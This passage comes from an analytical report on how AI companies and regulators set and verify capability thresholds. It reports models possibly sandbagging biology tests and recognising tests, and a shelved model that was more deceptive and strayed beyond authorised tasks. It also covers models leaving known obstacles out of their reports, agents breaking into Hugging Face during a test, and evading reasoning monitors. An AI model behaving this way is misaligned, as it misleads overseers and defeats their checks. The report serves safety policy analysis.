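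The ratings don't show how far apart the two models are. Sol would have received the same label whether it narrowly missed the High threshold or fell far below it. Outside benchmarks can at least show how much the models differ in general. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 57, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62. This agrees with OpenAI's ratings, since GPT-6 Astra was not High for self-improvement either. On the firm's robotics test, the two new models were a point apart, at 79 and 78.

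None of these scores could have replaced OpenAI's assessment. Models five points apart on the index received different ratings in self-improvement but the same rating in cybersecurity. The index also measures what one model can do on a task, while the High threshold depends on the total effect on researchers, which price partly determines. Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's index score at about 15% of the cost per task, so the same budget pays for more than six times as many tasks. A cheap model somewhat below the threshold in ability might speed up a laboratory's research more than an expensive one above it.

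A mistake about Sol's self-improvement rating would probably have changed little. The 2025 framework requires only one safeguard for a High rating in that area, a certain standard of security, and Sol already had to meet it because of its ratings in the other two areas. The rating matters more as a warning. OpenAI says it has a High threshold for self-improvement so that it can make enough progress on safety and security before a model reaches Critical, which would mean fully automated AI research.

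Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, praised OpenAI for giving Astra the High rating "rather than dodging". He was less confident about biology, where the new models did slightly worse on the High-level tests and slightly better on the Critical-level ones, and he raised the possibility that they had deliberately underperformed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. The 2025 framework tells staff who suspect underperformance to find a test that overcomes it or to use a conservative upper bound on the model's capability, but both are hard to do if the model gives few signs of holding back.

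### Alignment tests as a gate

The ratings described so far concern what a model can do, but a company can also decide not to release a model because of how it tends to behave. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

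OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether a model obeys warnings and restrictions, and whether it deceives users about its code or about a broken search tool. OpenAI applies such tests to internal use as well as to public release. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the main steps for internal deployment are testing alignment and monitoring behaviour.

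A high score on a capability threshold leads to more safeguards, while a bad score on an alignment gate can stop the release altogether. A false alarm at an alignment gate is therefore much more damaging to the company, which may lose months of work and revenue. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is good evidence that OpenAI sometimes acts on its tests even when it loses a lot by doing so, but it doesn't show that the gate catches most models that should fail.

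If a model fails a test, its developer can train it further and try again, but each retry makes an eventual pass weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests five equally unsafe versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. The problem is worse if the developer trains each version to do better on the same tests. New tests reduce this risk. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests in September, although this makes earlier and later results harder to compare.

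An average across alignment tests can also hide a failing. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For a company that lets agents work for days and reads only their reports, that result could matter more than all the others combined.

### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

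The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define levels of risk and to decide in advance which are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. When signatories apply these levels, they must include a safety margin for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. The code's examples of this uncertainty include a model that becomes more capable after its assessment, testers who fail to bring out its full ability, and attackers who get around the safeguards. Companies should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

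In the earlier example of a 50-task test, considering how harmful each of the two errors would be lowered the cutoff from 50% to 40%. That ten-point difference is a safety margin for chance error, but it would not cover weak tools. If better tools would raise a model's success rate from 44% to 60%, as in another earlier example, the margin for weak tools alone would have to be 16 points.

The code sets no number for the margin, so two companies could use very different margins and both claim to comply. When a threshold is defined only in words, such as "meaningful" help to a novice, it also isn't clear what the margin should be measured in. In practice, a company has to apply the margin to scores on its proxy tests, or require stronger evidence before concluding that a model is below the threshold, as Anthropic did in 2025.

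### The argument over judgement

Critics object that frameworks built on judgement commit companies to very little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes it for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards work. The framework also specifies almost nothing about the content of the tests, which the commentary calls a mixed bag. A company with such a framework could release nearly any model and claim to have followed its own rules.

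The argument for using judgment instead of a fixed cut-off is that every test has known faults, which a fixed cut-off would force a company to ignore. A model may fail because of a formatting error or pass because the answers were in its training data. Reviewers can correct for such faults by reading the transcripts, talking to experts and looking at several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's framework lists the soundness of a test's method as an example of what the Safety Advisory Group should consider.

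Anthropic's two decisions support both sides. With Opus 4, the uplift trial result was on the acceptable side of the threshold, but judgement made the company more cautious. With Opus 4.6, the automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and the company concluded that it had not by relying on judgement, mostly a staff survey. The critics' worry applies mainly to decisions like the second, because overriding a worrying score saves the company money and time. The company is unlikely to override a reassuring score without a real concern, since doing so costs it money.

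This suggests that a company could add safeguards on judgement alone but require stronger evidence, preferably from outsiders, before using judgement to set aside a test that a model has passed. The drawback is that, as tests saturate, nearly every new model would count as over the threshold until somebody built a harder test. That may be acceptable if crossing the threshold only triggers a narrow filter, but halting development because of an outdated test would be a very large burden.

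### Decisions without a known answer

A company's rating of a model can rarely be verified. Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, and the absence of a known attack doesn't show whether it had, because even a company that wrongly leaves out a safeguard will usually see nothing go wrong. If a model raised the annual chance of a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a decade would most likely pass without one at either rate.

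Even a dramatic incident may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's investigation. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires that "a model" be able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. People could reasonably disagree about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, whether the attack was new, and whether 700 cooperating agents count as one model.

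The published cases are also a biased sample. Companies choose what to put in a system card, and a model they abandon after poor results may never get one. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it released externally with a High rating in self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model had met that threshold earlier.

Developers could learn more about their past errors by retesting old models with newer tools. If a model that a company had ruled below a threshold turned out to be above it, that would be a clear miss, and a few dozen retests would give a rough error rate. Retesting would work better for cyberattacks, which testers can simulate closely, than for biological weapons, where the new tests would still be proxies.

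## Training compute, pretraining loss and capability indexes as triggers

Companies' judgements about capability thresholds are hard to check, partly because phrases like "meaningful help to a novice" are vague. Some laws and proposals instead base the threshold on an aggregate number, such as the computation used to train a model, its average error when predicting text, or its score on an index that combines many benchmarks. This makes it easier to agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the threshold may not separate dangerous models from safe ones.

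### Training compute in law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

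Developers can estimate training compute before training starts. For an ordinary language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text). A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

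These laws assume that more capable models take more compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that this assumption was weakening, because the gains from larger training runs seemed to be slowing and companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. Progress from pretraining has since sped up again, but compute has still become a worse proxy for capability, because developers need less of it for the same result. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind reasoning models cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance about tenfold. With that saving, a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations takes 3 × 10²⁵, so it falls outside California's definition even though it is just as capable.

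Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above that threshold. A threshold of 10²⁶ can therefore exclude the models that lawmakers most wanted to cover. Since June, Anthropic has called for lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers, according to 机器之心's Chinese report on Kaplan's post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The lower threshold would cover more models, but another tenfold gain in efficiency would cancel the change.

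### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different threshold in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. It is based on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (pretraining) and before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well.

To measure this, a tester takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability it gives to each token before that token appears. In an example from Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model sees "I really like" and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is

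*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th one. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. Lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 0.732. A model that gave every correct token a probability of about 40%, 47% or 48%, respectively, would have the same loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, estimates that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten. The code sample is small,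 and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and current methods of auditing models to work less well. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. If loss keeps falling at the recent pace, OpenAI's best internal model will reach 0.70 about two and a half months after November and 0.68 after four months. At the pace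 before 2026, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half.

He chose loss mainly because it summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, including abilities nobody has thought to test. Loss also saturates less easily than a benchmark, and a developer can measure it before starting reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the four difficulties that Pachocki himself names: comparison across labs, detachment from actionable evaluations, advances outside pretraining, and an unknown floor.

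Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 200. If the first model splits the text into 250 tokens and the second into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625. A limit of 0.68 would stop only the second model. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing by characters solves this problem, since both models in the example have a loss of 0.2 per character. The companies would also need a shared test text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide.

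The floor is the lowest loss any model could reach, and it is above zero because some text can't be predicted from what came before it. Nobody knows where the floor is, so it is hard to judge how much a given improvement matters. Reducing the loss from 0.732 to 0.70 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only 7% if it were 0.30.

### What one loss value can hide

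Pretraining loss is the log loss described earlier, averaged over tokens instead of patients, so an ability that affects only a few tokens hardly changes it. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a dangerous skill. A model without the skill gives those tokens a probability of 1%, and a model with it gives them 90%. The loss on each of these tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.0045, which is about ten days of progress at the recent pace. A model without the skill could reach the same loss by giving every other token a probability about half a percent higher.

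Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI's sample is code and may contain almost nothing about virology, so a model could learn a great deal about pathogens with no visible effect on its loss. A developer who learns that a model has reached a loss of 0.70 therefore still doesn't know which safeguards to add. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

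However, loss does track general ability. Raschka stresses that it doesn't measure success at tasks, but is fascinated by how well it still correlates with perceived performance in real use.

### Kaplan's reply

In the December 4 post, Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's in return, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. The strongest evidence combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives the values from Kaplan's charts:

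| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which taught the later models to reason at length. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. They all had a loss of about 0.279, measured on different text from OpenAI's, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

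Anthropic's more recent figures are kinder to Pachocki's proposal.

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The model with the lower loss has the higher score in 20 of the 21 pairs. The exception is the August model and Opus 5.5, which are less than two points apart. Loss seems to rank models well when a company's later training changes little, but badly when that training changes a lot, as it did with the first reasoning models. But a limit on loss would give companies a strong reason to change their later training.

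*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss is usually "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss means a model has learned a lot from pretraining, so it is probably at least fairly capable. A higher loss doesn't show that a model is weak, because reinforcement learning may have added abilities that loss doesn't measure. Loss can therefore help show that a model needs a closer look, but it can't provide the rule-out evidence a company needs before it releases a model without extra safeguards.

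Loss is also easy to make worse on purpose. Suppose a developer trained a model to reserve 3% of its probability for a nonsense token that never occurs. The probability of every real token would fall by 3%, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.97, or 0.03, about the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's November model. Customers wouldn't notice, because the developer could block the token in use. Auditors would probably catch this, but Kaplan lists subtler methods, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or using a different training objective. A company might make some of these changes for ordinary technical reasons, so it would be hard to say what counts as cheating. Making a model look weak on a capability index is riskier for the company, because it has to either sell a worse product or lie about its scores.

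Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also reports an automated alignment audit of four models that went through later training together. The models with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. The misbehaviour scores were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

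This is weak evidence for the objection. Testing the objection would require comparing models of similar ability, some with more pretraining and others with more reinforcement learning. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being in a test, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. Stronger pretraining also has a danger. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well.

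Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index applied after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models. The last two relate more directly to the dangers that worry both companies, but they are harder to reduce to a number that rivals would accept, as Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey for Opus 4.6 suggests.

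### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory to place models and benchmarks on one scale, treating each benchmark as a single test question. Epoch estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. If one model has a score only on an easy benchmark and another only on a hard one, Epoch can compare them through a third model with scores on both. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

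Epoch AI also publishes 90% intervals, which show how well the index could serve as a trigger. Suppose the threshold were 145. The interval for o1 was 140.9 to 143.7, entirely below the threshold, and the interval for o3 was 145.3 to 148.5, entirely above it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a best estimate of 144.6 and an interval of 142.6 to 147.3, so it could have been on either side. If the uncertainty above the best estimate follows a normal curve, the chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro was over the threshold was about 40%. A regulator who thought a missed crossing was 20 times as bad as a needless safeguard would have treated the model as over the threshold.

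Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian method in 2026. Such a method combines benchmark scores with prior assumptions to give each model a range of plausible capabilities, with a probability for each part of the range. This suits a threshold decision because the probability above the threshold is the chance that the model has crossed it. The prior assumptions matter most for models with few scores, which may include new frontier models.

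The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers about four months of progress. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is wider, covering nearly ten months. But the index is a precise measure only of general capability, and a single ability, even the most important one, can change without moving it much. Suppose the index combines 40 equally informative benchmarks, one of which measures skill in designing pathogens. If a new model performs on that benchmark as if it were 20 points more capable, its index score rises by only about half a point, or two weeks of ordinary progress.

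The answer can also depend on who calculates the index. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's numbers are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic also tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's version could therefore come partly from the settings.

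The index and pretraining loss have shown progress speeding up at different times. Epoch AI found that the best index score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was falling slowly. When the loss began to fall much faster in 2026, neither this index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR staff suggested, in a research note of December 5, that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Better use of output can raise benchmark scores while loss stays nearly the same. If this hypothesis is right, limits on the two measures would take effect at quite different times.

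### The case for a coarse trigger

Aggregates can still be useful as triggers. A capability assessment can take weeks, and the company conducting it has a stake in the result. A number that an auditor can check leaves less room for self-interested judgement, and some numbers are available before a model can do any harm.

| Trigger | When a developer knows it | What it leaves out | A way around it |
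|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms and data | Train more efficiently |
| Pretraining loss | Before reinforcement learning | Gains from later training | Make predictions slightly worse |
| Capability index | After training | Unusual strength in one area | Underperform or withhold scores |

How much the omissions matter depends on what the trigger sets off. Suppose developers release 50 models in a year and five of them need strict safeguards. A coarse trigger that sends 20 models for full assessment, including all five, saves 30 assessments, and its 15 false alarms take up only testers' time. If the trigger misses one of the five, nobody examines that model closely. Lowering the line might send 35 models for assessment and catch the missing one. That is worthwhile if missing the model is worse than doing 15 more assessments, which seems very likely.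 A first filter should therefore have a low line, so the European Union's 10²⁵ is more suitable than California's 10²⁶.

The same threshold is much harder to defend as a limit on development. A false alarm then stops a model instead of sending it for tests. A limit on pretraining loss, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5. A miss lets a company continue as if its model had passed.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, still support a limit on loss, though they think other ways of slowing AI down would be better. They aren't much troubled by the unknown floor or the weak connection between loss and particular dangers, because those problems concern when to impose a limit, and they believe the time has already come. Someone who thinks current models are safe enough to keep improving would need a better answer to both problems.

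They worry more about overhang, progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. If researchers kept finding better methods at the recent pace during a six-month pause, a developer could cut its loss by about 0.08 soon after the limit ended, enough to take a model from GPT-6.2 Astra's level to the bottom of Pachocki's window. A thief or a rival outside the agreement could use those methods sooner. Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay can be worthwhile even if faster progress follows, and that developers might lift the limit gradually. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods.

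They also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build more capable successors without crossing the limit on loss. They therefore consider the proposal incomplete rather than harmful, since companies that had agreed on one limit could add others. That depends on the first limit not becoming a substitute for the rest. Zach Stein-Perlman was less hopeful in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He called limits on models' capabilities a fundamentally bad way to slow AI development and preferred caps on compute or delays before companies use new models.

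## How to report accuracy at the threshold

A company that runs a full assessment of a model has to show how accurate that assessment is near the capability threshold. Exam boards, medical statisticians, glucose meter makers, and testers of face and voice recognition already have rules for reporting accuracy at a cutoff. AI companies could adapt some of these rules, though several have gaps.

### Exams

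The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are the main guidance for exam publishers in the United States. AERA, an association of education researchers, published the current edition with two other professional bodies in 2014. Under the Standards, a publisher who sets a cut score should report the standard error of measurement near it. If the exam sorts people into groups, such as pass and fail, the publisher should also estimate the percentage who would be in the same group on a second attempt.

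NCME's *Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025), a training module from another of the three bodies, quotes both rules from an earlier edition. That edition also told publishers to document why and how they chose the cut score. If participants exchanged information, publishers had to explain how the participants might have influenced one another.

An average error is a poor substitute for the error at the cut score. *Estimation of the Conditional Standard Error of Measurement for Stratified Tests*, from the testing organisation ETS, explains that scores on pass-or-fail exams tend to cluster between 80% and 90% correct, while the cut score is between 60% and 70%. Errors are largest for scores near 50%, so the average mostly reflects strong candidates and understates the error at the cut score. On a 100-question exam, chance alone gives a standard error of about 3.6 points at a true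 score of 85% and 4.8 points at 65%.

The current Standards also require separate precision figures for any part of an exam that people interpret on its own, because the total score can be consistent even when the scores on its parts are not. For an AI company, the threshold-level tasks are one such part.

### Face and voice recognition

A face recognition system compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. It makes a false match when it accepts a stranger and a false non-match when it rejects the right person. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plots the false match rate against the score threshold, so operators can choose the threshold that meets their security needs.

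NIST can then compare how often different algorithms miss true matches at the same false match rate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's algorithm missed 1.08% of true matches between border photographs at the default false match rate of one in a million. It would wrongly reject about 10,800 of every million honest travellers.

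Verifying such a low rate takes millions of comparisons, but testers can produce them easily by pairing photographs of different people. Photographs of 10,000 people give about 50 million pairs, although pairs that share a photograph are not fully independent. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a paper on speaker recognition software, uses the same method for voice recordings. Its rule of thumb is that a test set should be large enough to produce at least 30 errors of each type at every operating point of interest. With 30 errors, the 95% margin of error is about 36% of the measured error rate.

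A company can't create more capability tasks by pairing up the ones it has, but it could apply the 30-error rule to its misuse filters. To measure a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would need about 300,000 harmless messages, which would produce about 30 false positives.

A fixed false match rate is still an average over people. NIST notes that the rate varies with ethnicity, age and sex, so a threshold that gives one false match in a million overall may give a much higher rate in some groups.

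In speaker recognition, NIST also measures how well each system's scores work with a cut-off that the team can't adjust. NIST (2024) requires a system to give each pair of recordings a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the same speaker over a different one. The agency then applies its own cut-off and calculates the cost:

cost = *P*(miss) + β × *P*(false alarm), where β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − π)/π

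Here π is the base rate, and the cut-off is ln β. NIST counts the two errors as equally bad and uses base rates of 1% and 0.5%, which give β values of 99 and 199. A system that ignores the recording and always rejects the speaker has a cost of 1, so any system with a higher cost is worse than that.

Besides this actual cost, NIST calculates the minimum cost, which uses the cut-off that works best on the test data. Suppose a system misses 5% of true matches and raises false alarms on 0.1% of non-matches. With β at 99, its actual cost is 0.05 + 99 × 0.001, or 0.149. If the best cut-off would give 8% misses and 0.02% false alarms, the minimum cost is about 0.100. About a third of the actual cost comes from badly calibrated scores, which the developer can often fix without making the system better at recognising people.

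In *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) used this comparison and found that most of the best audio systems were well calibrated. Systems that combined audio with video had much lower costs than those using either alone, but their calibration errors remained high, mainly because of the video part. The researchers also resampled the speakers 1,000 times to put 95% intervals around the actual costs. The best audio system was significantly better than the others, but the next three did not differ significantly.

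### Glucose meters

People with diabetes use glucose meters to decide whether to eat sugar or inject insulin. The 2013 edition of the international standard ISO 15197 requires 95% of a meter's readings to be within 15 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) of the laboratory value if that value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% of it otherwise.

These limits restrict the size of an error, regardless of whether it changes the decision. Doctors generally treat glucose below 70 mg/dL as low. A meter could show 75 when the true value is 60, and the reading would count as accurate even though the user might not eat the sugar they need.

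The 95% requirement also pools low and high readings. About a fifth of the samples in the standard's specified mix are at or below 80 mg/dL, so a meter could be outside the limits for a quarter of those and still pass if it made no such errors elsewhere. The standard also requires 99% of readings to fall in zones of an error chart where a mistake would have little or no effect on the patient's health. Still, a separate pass rate for low readings would be more useful to someone who mainly needs warnings of low glucose.

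### Medical prediction models

Van Calster and colleagues assessed whether 32 performance measures for medical models were proper and had a clear purpose. A measure has a clear purpose if it either describes statistical performance alone or weighs the consequences of errors correctly. In the published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), 17 measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

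Accuracy is an improper score unless the threshold is 0.5 or equal to the base rate. In the earlier example, forecaster P could increase accuracy at a threshold of 0.12 by forecasting 10% for cases with a 15% risk, but this would raise the user's costs.

Van Calster and colleagues consider it essential to report four items: AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the forecasts for patients with and without the condition. Only the measure of clinical utility directly addresses whether doctors should use the model. They include AUC because a useful model has to separate the two groups of patients, but they reject the idea that any particular AUC makes a model useful.

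It also rejects fixing one error rate in advance. A rule that a test must find at least 90% of cancers can imply very different cut-offs depending on the base rate and the number of false alarms. The same objection applies to a fixed false match rate in face recognition. A rate of one in a million may be a fair basis for comparing algorithms, but a border agency and a phone maker have different base rates and face different consequences from errors, so each has to choose its own cut-off.

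Flores and colleagues suggest choosing a measure based on whether the decisions are independent of each other and whether the user knows the threshold exactly. For independent decisions with a roughly known threshold, they released briertools, a free package that calculates scores over a limited range of thresholds.

### A report for model B

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* offers the closest proposal for AI. It recommends that benchmark reports state the action the score should support, the evidence for it, the share of cases still undecided, what it would take to decide them, and the most useful next measurement.

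The paper tested the last idea on its materials data. One extra measurement chosen by its method decided 72.0% of cases, with 0.54% false decisions. Two other selection methods chose a different measurement, which decided only 15.1%, with 3.69% false decisions. This was a fairly easy test, however, because the first measurement was another estimate of the band gap, the property the decision depended on, while the second was an artificial variable resembling the benchmark's own evidence.

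An AI company could combine these practices in a short report, like the one below for model B, which solved 30 of 50 threshold-level tasks. The report assumes that a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a needless safeguard, and that B would run with the narrow filter from the 10-million-message example.

| What to report | Model B |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to add stronger safeguards before release |
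| Line | Solving half of all threshold-level tasks |
| Cost ratio | 4.8% |
| Tasks near the line | 50 of 1,000, with one attempt at each |
| Success rate on those tasks | 60%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 71% |
| Chance that B has crossed the line | 92% from an even prior chance, 56% from a prior chance of 10% |
| Result | Add the safeguards |
| Where the line would have to be to change the result | Above about 71% |
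| Filter's error rates | Misses 40% of harmful messages and flags 0.01% of harmless ones |
| Base rate and precision in use | 1 in 10,000 messages harmful, 37.5% of flags correct |

The rows on the decision, the evidence and the error rates adapt recommendations from the exam Standards, NIST and *Deployment-complete benchmarking*. None of these sources proposes publishing the chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or the point at which a different line would change the result. The rows on those two items follow from the decision theory, since the company should act when the chance of a crossing exceeds the cost ratio.

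The upper bound matters most to a company that wants to rule out a crossing. It would have to be below 50%, and B's is 71%, so it can't rule one out. Using the usual 95% level implies a judgement about how much worse a missed crossing is than a needless safeguard. With a uniform prior, it means accepting roughly a 5% chance of a missed crossing, which makes sense if a miss is 19 times as bad. A company that considered it 99 times as bad would need a 99% bound.

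The decision about B hardly depends on the prior, because the company could leave out the safeguards only if it had put the chance of a crossing below about 0.4% before testing. Small changes in the line wouldn't change the decision either. By contrast, moving the line from 50% to 52% would reverse the decision about the third model in the earlier example, which solved 20 of the 50 tasks.

The choice of threshold-level tasks can matter more than the reported percentage. If the company also counted all 250 medium tasks as threshold-level, model A would have solved 152 of 300. Its success rate would rise from 4% to 51%, which would be enough to pass. A report should therefore explain how the company decided which tasks were near the threshold.

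The company could also publish NIST's actual and minimum costs for the filter. If missing a harmful message is 100 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, and one message in 10,000 is harmful, β is about 100. The narrow filter then has a cost of 0.40 + 100 × 0.0001, or 0.41. The broad filter, which was 97% accurate on a balanced test, has a cost of 0.05 + 100 × 0.01, or 1.05, which is slightly worse than the cost of 1 for having no filter.

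### What system cards already include

AI companies report some of the items on this list. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 gave two numerical limits for its weapon-planning trial, along with the spread of scores in each group, so readers could estimate how uncertain the result was. Google DeepMind reported how many cybersecurity challenges Gemini 3 Pro solved in each of two sets. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 separated the tests used for a rating from those included only for information.

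Current reports mainly lack two things, how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm and the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, which could describe a 6% chance or a 60% chance. Figures for misuse filters often appear in separate papers and rarely include the base rate of misuse in real traffic.

### Thresholds stated in words

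Companies may object that a phrase like "meaningful help to a novice" doesn't translate naturally into a number. Exam boards have a similar problem with phrases like "minimally competent nurse". One common solution is the Angoff method, in which each member of an expert panel estimates the chance that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of an expert's estimates is that expert's pass mark, and the board averages these pass marks across the panel.

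A panel of biologists could do the same for a model that only just gives a novice meaningful help. Suppose five biologists put the line at 45%, 50%, 50%, 60% and 65% of the threshold-level tasks. Model B would need safeguards at all five lines, so the company would not have to settle the disagreement. The model that solved 20 tasks would need them only at the three lower lines. Publishing the range would show readers that the decision about this model depended on what counts as "meaningful" help.

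The old exam rule about influence between participants would be useful here and for staff surveys like the one Anthropic relied on for Opus 4.6.

The panel's number would still apply only to the proxy test, so the biologists could agree on the number but be wrong about whether a model that reaches it is dangerous.

### The cost of more tasks

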